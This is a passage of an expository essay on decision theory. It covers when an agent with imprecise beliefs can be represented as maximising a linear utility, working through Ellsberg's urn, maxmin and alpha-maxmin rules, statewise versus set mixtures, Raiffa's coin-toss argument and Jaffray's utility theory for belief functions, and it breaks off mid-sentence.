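# Representing an agent with imprecise beliefs as maximising expected utility: axioms and counterexamples

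## What it takes to represent an agent as maximising expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. It describes an agent by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent likes better, and a probability function, which assigns each event a number between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. An agent conforms to the theory when it always chooses an option with the highest expected utility.

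A Bayesian agent always has such a probability function, but an agent's information is often too limited to determine one. Someone who knows only that an urn holds black and white balls has no evidence that half are black rather than two fifths or seven tenths. Decision theorists call this uncertainty ambiguity, and many of them allow an agent facing it to have imprecise beliefs. In the most common version, the agent holds a credal set, the set of probability distributions over states of the world that it takes seriously. Hill (2018) notes in *Decision under Uncertainty* that economists call these distributions multiple priors. Others use belief functions, which put weight on whole sets of possibilities.

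When an agent has several probability distributions, an option has several expected utilities, so the instruction to maximise expected utility no longer settles what to choose. Representation theorems are used to determine whether the agent's choices can still be represented as maximising some quantity, and whether that quantity averages in the way that expected utility does.

### What a representation theorem establishes

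A representation theorem starts from a preference ranking, which specifies, for any two options, which one the agent would choose or whether it is indifferent. The theorem lists conditions on the ranking, called axioms, and proves that any ranking that meets them can be represented by a function of a particular form. A function represents a ranking if it gives option A at least as high a number as option B exactly when the agent likes A at least as much as B (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, 2022).

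The agent need not compute this function, or even have the concept of it. The theorem applies equally to an agent that chooses by habit and one that calculates, provided the agent's choices satisfy the axioms. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* says that rational decision makers "merely act as if they maximize subjective expected utility".

Some philosophers take utility to be a real quantity, such as strength of desire, while others take it to be a convenient way of writing preferences down. The draft paper *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses Zynda's observation (2000) that whenever preferences fit expected utility with some probability function, they also fit the maximisation of some other quantity with degrees of belief that are not probabilities. For example, we can replace every probability by its square and take square roots again in the formula for an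 option's value, which leaves all the choices the same. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, go further and argue that representation theorems can neither tell us what degrees of belief and utilities are nor justify the demand that we maximise expected utility. These disputes matter for psychology and the foundations of rationality, but they don't affect the mathematical question of whether a given ranking has a representation of a given form, because the answer depends only on the ranking.

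### Lotteries, acts and belief states

The things an agent ranks include lotteries and acts. A lottery is a known probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 0.5 chance of $100, a 0.3 chance of $300 and a 0.2 chance of $200. An act is an option described by its outcome in each state of the world. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, the act of cracking one more egg into an omelette results in a large omelette if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten.

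An act and a probability function together yield a lottery, in which the probability of an outcome is the total probability of the states in which the act leads to it (Denœux and Shenoy 2020, *An interval-valued utility theory for decision making with Dempster-Shafer belief functions*). If the egg is fresh with probability 0.9, cracking it is a lottery with a 0.9 chance of a large omelette. If the agent instead has a credal set in which the probability of a fresh egg runs from 0.7 to 0.95, repeating the calculation for each distribution in the set gives a set of lotteries.

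An agent's belief state for an option is what it believes about the option's outcome. A Bayesian's belief state is a lottery, while that of an agent with imprecise beliefs is a set of lotteries or a belief function over outcomes. In *The von Neumann/Morgenstern Approach to Ambiguity*, Dumav and Stinchcombe take belief states as the objects of choice from the start, and study preferences over sets of lotteries the way earlier theorists studied preferences over single lotteries.

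### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic theorem for lotteries in 1944. Let L, M and N be lotteries, and write pL + (1 − p)N for the gamble that leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the axioms are:

- Completeness: for any L and M, the agent likes L at least as much as M, or M at least as much as L.
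- Transitivity: if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the ranking, then for some p the agent is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
- Independence: for any p above 0, it likes L at least as much as M exactly when it likes pL + (1 − p)N at least as much as pM + (1 − p)N.

A ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. This function is unique up to scale and origin, so the only permissible changes are to multiply every utility by the same positive number and to add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

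Independence contributes most to the result. The usual defence of it is based on a coin toss. On tails the agent gets N whatever it chose, and on heads it gets whichever of L and M it chose, so its choice should depend only on how it ranks L and M. Continuity fails for an agent that gives some outcome infinite value, as in Pascal's wager, because even a tiny chance of that outcome outweighs any finite good. Completeness has been in doubt from the beginning, and von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious".

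Writing pL + (1 − p)N as a lottery also assumes that the agent treats a two-stage gamble as equivalent to the one-stage lottery with the same overall chances. For example, a half chance of a half chance of $100 counts as a quarter chance of $100. Denœux and Shenoy, who follow Luce and Raiffa's textbook version of the axioms, list this reduction of compound lotteries as a separate assumption.

### The Herstein–Milnor theorem

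In *An Axiomatic Approach to Measurable Utility* (Econometrica, 1953), I. N. Herstein and John Milnor generalised the theorem from lotteries to any collection of objects that can be mixed. Mixing x and y with weights λ and 1 − λ gives an object written λx + (1 − λ)y. Mongin (2001), in *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, sets out their three rules for the operation. Giving x the full weight returns x. Swapping the two objects along with their weights changes nothing. Mixing a mixture of x and y with y again multiplies the weights on x, so mixing a half-and-half mixture of x and y equally with y gives x a weight of one quarter.

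These rules allow collections in which blending does not resemble averaging. Mongin constructs one with three objects, where every blend of x and y is y, every blend of y and z is z, and every blend of z and x is x. Two further rules exclude such cases. Mixing two different objects with a third must never make them the same, and the order in which three objects are blended must not matter. A collection that also obeys these rules has exactly the structure of ordinary weighted averages. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) reserves the name "mixture space" for these stricter collections. Herstein and Milnor's theorem holds for both kinds of collection.

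Suppose that an agent ranks the members of a mixture space, that the ranking is complete and transitive, and that it satisfies two more conditions. The independence axiom is the one above with arbitrary objects in place of lotteries: mixing x and y with the same third object z, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. The continuity axiom concerns the weights λ for which λx + (1 − λ)y is at least as good as z, and likewise those for which it is at most as good. If weights in either group come closer and closer to some limit, the limit belongs to the group too. Under these conditions there is a function U such that

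U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when the agent likes x at least as much as y, and

U(λx + (1 − λ)y) = λU(x) + (1 − λ)U(y).

The second line makes U a linear utility, meaning that its value for a mixture is the weighted average of its values for the parts. Like the utility in the earlier theorem, U is unique up to scale and origin. Conversely, any ranking with a linear utility satisfies all the axioms, so a single violation of independence shows that no linear utility exists for that way of mixing.

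The representation does not depend much on the exact wording of the axioms. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, points out that Herstein and Milnor needed independence only for indifferent objects and only for half-and-half mixtures. Uyanik and Khan (2022), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, show that several continuity conditions are interchangeable here. One is the Archimedean condition, under which, if x is better than y and y is better than z, some mixture of x and z is better than y and another is worse.

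The proof shows how to find the utility in practice, at least when there is a best object and a worst one. Denti's version assigns utility 1 to the best object and 0 to the worst. By independence, mixtures of the two get better as the weight on the best object grows. By continuity, any object x is indifferent to exactly one of these mixtures, and U(x) is the weight on the best object in that mixture. Suppose U(x) = 0.6 and U(y) = 0.2. By independence, a half-and-half mixture of x and y is indifferent to a half-and-half mixture of their matching mixtures, which has weight 0.4 on the best object, the average of 0.6 and 0.2. So U is linear. Expected utility for lotteries follows because a lottery is a mixture of sure outcomes.

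The argument doesn't depend on what the objects are. They could be lotteries, paints or drinks, which is why one can try applying it to belief states. In 2001 Mongin described lotteries as virtually the only use decision theorists made of this algebra. Twenty years later McCarthy and colleagues listed acts among its applications, along with certain measures that represent imprecise probabilities.

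This generality means that the axioms may be unreasonable for the objects in question. McCarthy and colleagues give the example of drinks made from coffee, milk and sugar in different proportions. These drinks form a mixture space, but few people's tastes satisfy independence on it. A linear utility would never rank a blend above the best of its ingredients, yet people who take milk in their coffee often prefer the blend to either milk or coffee alone. The rules for mixing can also fail. Mongin cites a report that two different petrols, each with an octane number of 100, can blend into one with 105. Anyone who wants a linear utility over belief states therefore has to specify how two of them mix, since there is more than one way, and then defend independence for that operation.

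### The sure-thing principle and Ellsberg's urn

Savage's 1954 theorem starts from preferences over acts instead of lotteries, and derives from these preferences alone both a utility function and a unique probability function. Its counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle: if two acts give the same outcome whenever some event occurs, replacing that outcome with any other in both acts does not change the agent's preference between them.

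In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described bets for which many people's preferences change. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. A winning bet is worth 1 and a losing bet 0.

| Bet on | If red | If black | If yellow | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 | 1 | 0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
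| red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

According to Dumav and Stinchcombe (who use green and blue balls instead of black and yellow), people in experiments most commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. In both cases they prefer the bet whose chances they know.

No single probability function fits this pattern. Let P(R), P(B) and P(Y) be the agent's probabilities for the three colours. If it prefers whichever bet is likelier to win, the preference for red over black requires

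P(R) > P(B),

and the preference for black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow requires

P(B) + P(Y) > P(R) + P(Y).

Subtracting P(Y) from both sides of the second inequality gives P(B) > P(R), which contradicts the first. The argument does not use the number of red balls. It also holds however much the agent values the prize, as long as it would rather win than lose, so a different utility function does not remove the contradiction.

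The table also shows where the pattern violates the sure-thing principle. The bets on red and on black both pay 0 if the ball is yellow. If both paid 1 on yellow instead, they would become the bets on red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow. An agent that obeys the principle and prefers red to black must therefore also prefer red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow, but Ellsberg's bettors prefer black-or-yellow. A strict Bayesian has to call these bettors irrational. Hill remarks that some find this drastic, which is a fair reaction given how natural the choices seem to the people who make them.

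### The maxmin and alpha-maxmin rules

An agent with a credal set can make Ellsberg's choices by following the maxmin rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatised in 1989. Under this rule, the agent chooses the option whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. For Ellsberg's urn, the credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3, black some probability b between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the remaining 2/3 − b. With payoffs of 1 and 0, an option's expected utility is its probability of winning. The lowest expected utility is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, because b might be 0, so the agent prefers red to black. It is 2/3 for black-or-yellow and only 1/3 for red-or-yellow, because there might be no yellow balls, so the agent prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow.

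The rule is very cautious. Since black scores 0, the agent would rather bet on the one winning ball in an urn of 100 than on black. Hill discusses an objection of this sort and a possible reply, that a credal set may be narrower than the information allows. If the agent takes seriously only values of b between 0.2 and 0.4, say, black scores 0.2 and the agent prefers it to the one-in-100 bet. But Hill explains that nobody can then tell from the agent's choices whether the narrower set reflects firmer beliefs or a greater tolerance for uncertainty.

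Another remedy is to let the best case count too. Under the alpha-maxmin rule, also called the Hurwicz rule, the agent scores an option by

alpha × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − alpha) × (highest expected utility),

where alpha is a number between 0 and 1. Setting alpha to 1 gives back the maxmin rule. On the full credal set for the urn, red scores 1/3 whatever alpha is, while black scores alpha · 0 + (1 − alpha) · 2/3. The agent prefers red when

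1/3 > (1 − alpha) · 2/3,

that is, when alpha exceeds 1/2. Black-or-yellow always scores 2/3, and red-or-yellow scores alpha · 1/3 + (1 − alpha) · 1, or 1 − 2 · alpha/3. The agent prefers black-or-yellow when

2/3 > 1 − 2 · alpha/3,

which again means alpha above 1/2. So the rule yields Ellsberg's pattern exactly when alpha exceeds 1/2. At alpha = 3/4, for instance, black scores 1/6 against 1/3 for red, and red-or-yellow scores 1/2 against 2/3 for black-or-yellow.

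Dumav and Stinchcombe rewrite the score of a bet whose chance of winning lies between m − r and m + r as m − (2 · alpha − 1)r, which is the midpoint minus a term proportional to the interval's width. Each ambiguous bet on the urn has the same midpoint as the bet with known chances that it competes against, so the sign of that term determines which bet scores higher. Both comparisons therefore have the same threshold, alpha = 1/2.

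With other midpoints, the same agent can prefer the bet with unknown probabilities. Hill mentions that when the unknown urn may hold ten colours instead of two, people tend to prefer betting on it to betting on an urn that they know holds the ten colours in equal numbers. An agent with alpha = 0.7 that considers every composition possible has the same preference, since it scores a bet on the known urn at 0.1 and a bet on the unknown one at 0.3. Yet this agent also makes Ellsberg's choices on the urn of 90 balls. The maxmin rule cannot produce both results.

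An alpha-maxmin agent with alpha above 1/2 violates the sure-thing principle, so it has no expected utility representation of Savage's kind. It may still have a linear utility over its belief states. Herstein and Milnor's theorem applies to sets of lotteries once a rule for mixing two sets is defined, and whether the agent's ranking satisfies independence depends on that rule.

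## Choosing how options are mixed

Two bets on Ellsberg's urn show that whether independence holds depends on the rule for mixing. If b is again the probability of black, a bet on black wins with probability b and a bet on yellow wins with probability 2/3 − b. Both probabilities range over [0, 2/3], so the maxmin rule values each bet at 0.

### Two mixtures of the same bets

A statewise mixture averages the results of two acts separately in each state. *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* (Saito, 2014) defines it for acts that pay in units of utility. Mixing f and g with weights x and 1 − x gives the act that pays x · f(s) + (1 − x) · g(s) in each state s. The half-and-half mixture of the bets on black and yellow is as follows.

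| Act | If red | If black | If yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| bet on black | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bet on yellow | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| statewise mixture | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Its expected utility is

b/2 + (2/3 − b)/2 = 1/3,

because b cancels. The payoff of 1/2 could be a prize worth half as much as the full one, or a half chance of the full prize. On the second reading the agent wins with probability exactly 1/3, as it would with a bet on red.

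A set mixture averages every member of one set of lotteries with every member of the other. Let p be a possible winning chance for the bet on black and q one for the bet on yellow, each in [0, 2/3]. The set mixture contains p/2 + q/2 for every combination of p and q, including both at 0 and both at 2/3, so its winning chance still ranges over all of [0, 2/3].

The maxmin rule values the statewise mixture at 1/3 and the set mixture at 0. Each bet alone is worth 0, so the rule is linear for the set mixture but not for the statewise one. It is also linear for set mixtures of other bets, because p and q can vary freely and the lowest value of xp + (1 − x)q is therefore the weighted average of their lowest values. The highest values average in the same way, so the alpha-maxmin rule is linear too, as Dumav and Stinchcombe prove for sets of lotteries in general. In a statewise mixture, p and q both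 depend on b, and the b that is worst for one bet may be best for the other. The lowest value of the mixture can then be higher than the weighted average of the two lowest values, but never lower.

The same maxmin agent satisfies independence under set mixing but violates it under statewise mixing. The agent is indifferent between black and yellow, so independence requires it to remain indifferent when each is mixed half and half with black. Under set mixing it does, because both mixtures have the range [0, 2/3]. Under statewise mixing, black mixed with black is still black, worth 0, while yellow mixed with black is worth 1/3, so the agent strictly prefers the second mixture.

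An alpha-maxmin agent values each single bet at (1 − alpha) · 2/3 and the statewise mixture at 1/3, so the same result holds for every other value of alpha except 1/2, where the two values are equal. When alpha is 1/4, the agent values each bet at 1/2 and prefers either bet to the mixture, because mixing removes the favourable possibilities along with the unfavourable ones.

### What belief states leave out

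A theorist choosing between the two mixtures cannot apply statewise mixing to belief states, because its result depends on more than the belief states of the bets being mixed. The bets on black and on yellow have the same belief state, namely the set of lotteries that win with a chance between 0 and 2/3. An operation on belief states would therefore give the same result whichever of the two bets we mixed with black. But mixing black statewise with itself gives the range [0, 2/3], while mixing it statewise with yellow gives exactly 1/3.

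The missing information is that the same unknown, b, determines both winning chances, and raises one as it lowers the other. Replacing each bet by its range of chances removes b, and we can't tell from the two ranges whether the chances move together, move in opposite directions or are unrelated. Acts keep this information because they specify what happens in each state. We can therefore apply Herstein and Milnor's theorem with statewise mixtures when the objects are acts, but not when they are belief states.

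A similar loss occurs even when all the probabilities are known. Dean and Ortoleva, in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, study mixtures of lotteries that average the prizes instead of the probabilities. Take two lotteries that each pay 10 or 0 units of utility with even chances. If they always pay out together, their average is again 10 or 0 with even chances. If one pays exactly when the other does not, the average is 5 for certain. Since a description of each lottery on its own does not settle which of these is right, Dean and Ortoleva define the mixture as the set of all the lotteries that some joint distribution would produce. (The mixtures in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem avoid the problem because they average probabilities, so the agent only ever plays out one of the lotteries.)

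Set mixing deals with unknown chances in much the same way, by allowing every pairing of p and q. The set mixture therefore always contains the belief state of the statewise mixture, and may contain more. Someone who knows only the options' belief states can use the set mixture as an outer bound on the belief state of the statewise mixture.

### Bets on separate urns

The two mixtures agree when the options share no unknown. Suppose there are two urns that each fit Ellsberg's description, with black probabilities b₁ and b₂, and suppose any composition of the first is compatible with any composition of the second. Mix a bet on black from the first urn with a bet on yellow from the second. The statewise mixture wins with probability

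b₁/2 + (2/3 − b₂)/2.

This is 0 if the first urn has no black balls and the second has no yellow ones, and 2/3 if the first has no yellow balls and the second has no black ones. Every value in between is also possible, so the range is [0, 2/3], the same as for the set mixture, and the maxmin rule gives 0 in both cases.

Two urns can be separate without being unconnected. If the agent knows that someone filled both urns in the same proportions, b₁ and b₂ are equal and the statewise mixture wins with probability 1/3, just as it does with a single urn. In an intermediate case, the agent knows only that the numbers of black balls in the urns differ by at most nine. b₁ and b₂ then differ by at most 0.1, and since the formula above equals 1/3 + (b₁ − b₂)/2, the winning chance lies between about 0.28 and 0.38. A maxmin agent that used the set mixture here would value the option at 0, even though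 its information guarantees a winning chance of about 0.28.

### Raiffa's coin toss

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, made the best-known argument about mixing and ambiguity in 1961, arguing against Ellsberg. Ellsberg quotes it at length and replies in his 1962 doctoral dissertation, *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision* (Ellsberg 2001).

Raiffa considers a bettor with Ellsberg's preferences, who prefers a bet on red to one on black, and a bet on black-or-yellow to one on red-or-yellow. He offers the bettor two options that depend on the toss of a fair coin. Option A is a bet on red if the coin lands heads and on black-or-yellow if it lands tails. Option B is a bet on black if it lands heads and on red-or-yellow if it lands tails. However the coin lands, A gives the bet that the bettor prefers, so it seems that the bettor must prefer A. But Raiffa then compares the options by the colour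 of the ball instead.

| Option | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wins on heads | wins on tails | wins on tails |
| B | wins on tails | wins on heads | wins on tails |

For every colour, each option has an even chance of winning. Raiffa concludes that A and B are equivalent, that "something must give", and that the bettor ought to give up the original preferences.

A maxmin agent uses set mixtures if it values the bets separately for heads and tails and then averages the two values. A is then worth (1/3 + 2/3)/2 = 1/2 and B is worth (0 + 1/3)/2 = 1/6. If the agent instead works out the chance of winning for each colour of ball, it uses statewise mixtures, and A and B are both worth 1/2.

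Ellsberg accepts the accounting by colour and is indifferent between A and B, but rejects the step from the preferences between single bets to a preference for A. Raiffa had called this step strict dominance, but one option dominates another only if it is at least as good in every state, and a state here includes both the coin and the ball. If the ball is red and the coin lands tails, B wins and A loses, so A does not dominate B. The step relies instead on independence, the axiom in dispute. Ellsberg seems right about this. Raiffa's argument proves that Ellsberg's preferences, independence and the equivalence of A and B are jointly inconsistent, but someone who already doubts independence for such mixtures can keep the other two.

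A simpler version of the argument needs only one coin toss. A bettor who may choose the colour freely can toss a coin to decide between black and yellow, which gives a 1/3 chance of winning without betting on red. On this argument, the bettor has no reason to pay more for a bet on red. Ellsberg replies that his choices never included this option. When the only alternative to red is black, a coin toss cannot make the bet on black unambiguous.

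Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, show why this reply matters with a variant in which tossing a coin is strictly better. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and another holds 100 green or yellow balls in unknown proportion. A bet on white wins with probability 0.49, while tossing a coin to choose between green and yellow wins with probability 0.5 whatever the second urn contains. If the coin-toss bet is on the menu, an agent that never picks an option when another is better in every state cannot choose white. But the menu might contain only bets on white, green and yellow, because the agent has no coin or cannot commit itself to the result, and an ambiguity-averse agent can then choose white. If an agent that cannot commit tosses a coin and gets green, it faces an ambiguous bet that it likes less than the coin toss, so it wants to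 toss again and may end up betting on white.

The statistician John Pratt also argued to Ellsberg that a bettor who commits to the ambiguous bets before a coin toss will regret it afterwards and pay to switch. Ellsberg replied that he would not pay, because he would value an ambiguous bet more highly if he knew that a fair coin had selected it from a balanced pair than if it were offered on its own. This position is consistent, but it requires him to value the same bet differently depending on how it became available, and no ranking of acts or belief states alone can express that.

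### Whether the coin or the draw comes first

Another set of replies to Raiffa depends on the order of events. Saito points out that accounting by the colour of the ball is natural if the draw comes first and the coin second. If the coin comes first, it seems just as natural to do the accounting by the face of the coin, and then the agent faces an ambiguous bet whichever way it lands. For a maxmin agent that tosses a coin between black and yellow, the two calculations are:

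- Draw first: the lowest value, over all b, of b/2 + (2/3 − b)/2, which is 1/3.
- Coin first: half the lowest value of b plus half the lowest value of 2/3 − b, which is 0.

A Bayesian gets the same answer from both, because it only takes averages and their order doesn't matter. When one step takes a minimum and the other takes an average, changing their order can change the result.

Saito weights the two calculations according to the agent's own belief about whether randomising removes the uncertainty. The agent gives weight δ to the value of the statewise mixture and 1 − δ to the average of the separate values, and picks the odds of the randomisation to maximise the total. For a free choice between black and yellow, the best odds are even, and the total is δ · 1/3 + (1 − δ) · 0 = δ/3. Raiffa assumes that δ = 1. An agent with δ = 0.6 values the free choice at 0.2 and would still rather bet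 on red.

Much of the theory of ambiguity fixes whether the ambiguous source or the randomising device resolves first. In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced a framework in which an act assigns a lottery to each state, as if a horse race came first and the winning horse determined which roulette wheel to spin. They explicitly assumed that the agent does not care whether the wheel is spun before or after the race. According to *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty* (Monet and Vergopoulos, 2023), the ambiguous source resolves first in the version that later theorists took from Peter Fishburn and David Schmeidler. If an urn contains only two colours, in unknown proportions, then in that version tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on is the same act as betting on heads, because both give an even chance of winning in every state. The agent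 therefore cannot prefer one to the other.

Monet and Vergopoulos develop the opposite order, in which the coin-toss bet is as ambiguous as the two bets it combines. They think the right order depends on the application, and that many decision problems do not specify one. Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), in *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation*, had already found that the framework affects whether agents with non-additive beliefs, whose degrees of belief need not add up like probabilities, strictly prefer to randomise. These agents can have that preference in Anscombe and Aumann's framework, but in one like Savage's they are indifferent to randomising unless they prefer one randomising device to another with the same probabilities.

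However, the order of events matters less than this debate suggests. If someone fills the urn first, the coin-toss bet between black and yellow wins with probability 1/3 for every possible b, whether the toss comes before or after the draw. Tossing the coin first only changes when the agent applies its rule. An agent that evaluates the whole plan in advance and sticks to it has no reason to treat the plan as ambiguous.

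The order does affect the chances if the contents of the urn can depend on the coin. An opponent who fills the urn after seeing the toss could leave out the black balls on heads, when the agent is betting on black, and the yellow balls on tails, when the agent is betting on yellow. The urn's contents after heads and after tails are then two separate unknowns, so the winning chance can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The set mixture is correct here even though there is only one urn.

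*A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2003) also defines mixtures of acts without a coin, from preferences alone, and with the same algebra as mixtures that use a random device. The method finds, for two outcomes, a third whose utility is halfway between theirs. Dean and Ortoleva's adaptation tests whether z is halfway between x and y by using two sure outcomes. The agent finds one as good as an even chance of x or z, and the other as good as an even chance of z or y. If the agent is indifferent between an even chance of these two sure outcomes and an even chance of x or y, then z is halfway. For an agent whose utility is money, the outcome halfway between $10 and $0 is $5. The two sure outcomes are then $7.50 and $2.50, which average $5, as do $10 and $0.

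With such an outcome available, the statewise mixture of the bets on black and yellow is an act that pays the halfway prize if the ball is black or yellow and nothing if it is red. This act involves no coin, so there is no order of events to consider. The maxmin rule still values it at 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3, and the bets on black and on yellow at 0 each. Appealing to the order of events may answer Raiffa's argument, but it doesn't restore independence for statewise mixtures.

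### A rule for choosing the mixture

The choice of mixture depends on whether the same value of each unknown applies to both options. If it does, and the agent will keep whichever bet the coin selects, the statewise mixture is right. This covers a single urn filled before the toss, and any act that pays intermediate prizes without a coin. If the unknowns can take any combination of values, as with unconnected urns or an opponent who fills the urn after seeing the coin, the set mixture gives the same answer as a full calculation and is easier to use. If the unknowns are partly connected, as with the two urns that differ by at most nine black balls, one has to list the combinations the agent takes seriously and calculate the chance of winning for each.

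An agent that will instead apply its rule afresh after the toss can count on the average of the values it will then place on the two bets. For a maxmin agent, this average is the value of the set mixture, even if the bets share an unknown.

A theorist who wants a linear utility over belief states cannot use statewise mixing. The set mixture is well defined, but its utility may differ from what the agent would pay for the actual combination when the options depend on the same unknown. For bets on black and yellow from a single urn, the set mixture has utility 0, but the agent would pay 1/3 for the combination.

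## Building a linear utility when beliefs are belief functions

A linear utility is easiest to build when an agent's beliefs are belief functions. A belief function assigns weights to sets of possibilities, and mixing two of them only requires averaging their weights. In *Linear utility theory for belief functions*, Jaffray (1989) applied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to these mixtures. The resulting theory generalises expected utility and separates the agent's attitude to ambiguity from its attitude to risk.

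### Masses, belief and plausibility

Arthur Dempster introduced belief functions in the 1960s for statistical inference, and Glenn Shafer developed them into a general theory of evidence in 1976. To specify one, we assign a mass m(A) to every set of possibilities A. Masses are never negative, the empty set has mass 0, and all the masses sum to 1. The mass on A is the weight of evidence that the truth lies somewhere in A, with nothing to indicate where. Two sums then describe the agent's view of any event A:

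Bel(A) = the total mass on sets that lie wholly inside A,

Pl(A) = the total mass on sets that have at least one member in A.

Bel(A) is the belief in A, and Pl(A) is its plausibility. For Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls, the mass is 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}. Bel({black}) is 0, because {black} itself has no mass, and Pl({black}) is 2/3.

If only single possibilities have mass, belief and plausibility coincide and we have an ordinary probability distribution. If one set has all the mass, the agent knows only that the truth is in that set. As Denœux (2018) explains in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, each belief function also has a credal set, which contains every distribution we can get by dividing each set's mass among its members. Bel(A) and Pl(A) are the lowest and highest probabilities of A in this credal set. Many credal sets, however, do not come from masses.

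*Decision Making with Belief Functions* (Jaffray and Wakker, 1994) illustrates this with a television shop. At closing time, the retailer must decide whether to serve one last customer, who is certain to buy a set, or leave in time for a concert. Televisions come in three price ranges, and 60% of customers own a Low set, 30% a Medium one and 10% a High one. Buyers either stay in their range or move up to the next, and the retailer has no idea which a given customer will do. A Low owner will therefore buy something in {Low, Medium}, a Medium owner something in {Medium, High}, and a High owner another High set.

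| The customer buys | Mass | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Low or Medium | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Low or High | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Medium or High | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| any of the three | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These masses describe states of the world, whereas the agent cares about outcomes. An act carries the belief function from one to the other by moving the mass on each set of states to the set of outcomes that the act can yield there. A bet on black, for example, yields either a win or a loss on {black, yellow}, so the mass of 2/3 moves to the set {win, lose}. On {red} it can only lose, so 1/3 moves to {lose}. The four bets on the urn become:

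| Bet on | Mass on {win} | Mass on {lose} | Mass on {win, lose} |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| black | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

### Averaging masses

To mix two belief functions with weights x and 1 − x, we average their masses set by set:

m(B) = x · m₁(B) + (1 − x) · m₂(B).

The new masses are non-negative and sum to 1, so the mixture is a belief function too. The rules for a mixture space hold because they hold for averages of numbers. A half-and-half mixture of the bets on red and on black has mass 1/6 on {win}, 1/2 on {lose} and 1/3 on {win, lose}, so its chance of winning lies between 1/6 and 1/2.

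The set mixture gives the same range, and the two operations always agree. Any way of dividing the averaged masses corresponds to dividing both original lists in the same proportions, which picks one distribution from each credal set. Averaging masses therefore fails to account for any unknown that the two options have in common, just as set mixing does.

Jaffray (1991) argues in *Linear Utility Theory And Belief Functions* that a property of these mixtures justifies applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to them. The usual coin-toss defence of independence also applies, though, as with set mixtures, it is most convincing when the options don't depend on the same unknown.

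### Jaffray's representation

Suppose that an agent's ranking of belief functions over a finite set of outcomes is complete and transitive, and satisfies independence and continuity for averaged masses. By Herstein and Milnor's theorem, the ranking has a linear utility U. Now every belief function is itself a mixture, because it is the average, weighted by its masses, of simpler belief functions that each put all their mass on one set. Write U(B) for the utility of knowing that the outcome lies in B and nothing more. Linearity then gives

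U(m) = the sum, over all sets B, of m(B) · U(B).

This linear utility is ordinary expected utility when every mass is on a single outcome. Otherwise the agent needs a utility for every set of outcomes that might carry mass, and with ten outcomes there can be up to 1,023 such sets. In *An Introduction to Decision Making When Uncertainty Is Not Just Risk*, Hendon, Jacobsen and colleagues (1992) also doubt that the utility of a bare set is as easy to interpret as the utility of a particular outcome.

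Jaffray solves both problems with one more axiom, dominance. If the worst outcome in set A is at least as good as the worst in set B, and the same holds for their best outcomes, then the agent likes A at least as much as B. So the agent is indifferent between two sets with the same worst and best outcomes, whatever other outcomes they contain. This is surprising at first. Denœux and Shenoy compare the sets {$0, $1, $1,000} and {$0, $999, $1,000}, and remark that most people might well prefer the second. They then consider four acts for an agent that knows nothing about which of four states is true.

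| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | $0 | $1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| f₂ | $0 | $0 | $999 | $1,000 |
| g₁ | $0 | $1 | $1 | $1,000 |
| g₂ | $0 | $999 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The acts f₁ and g₁ both lead to the set with $1, and f₂ and g₂ both lead to the set with $999. f₁ is at least as good as f₂ in every state, so the set with $1 cannot be worse. g₂ is at least as good as g₁ in every state, so the set with $999 cannot be worse either. An agent that ranks acts only by their sets of possible outcomes must therefore be indifferent between the two sets. Jaffray shows that one can construct such acts for any two sets that meet the conditions of the axiom.

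Once U(B) depends only on the worst and best outcomes in B, we can measure it with lotteries. Call these outcomes w and b, and let alpha be the number that makes the agent indifferent between

- learning only that the outcome is at least as good as w and at most as good as b, and
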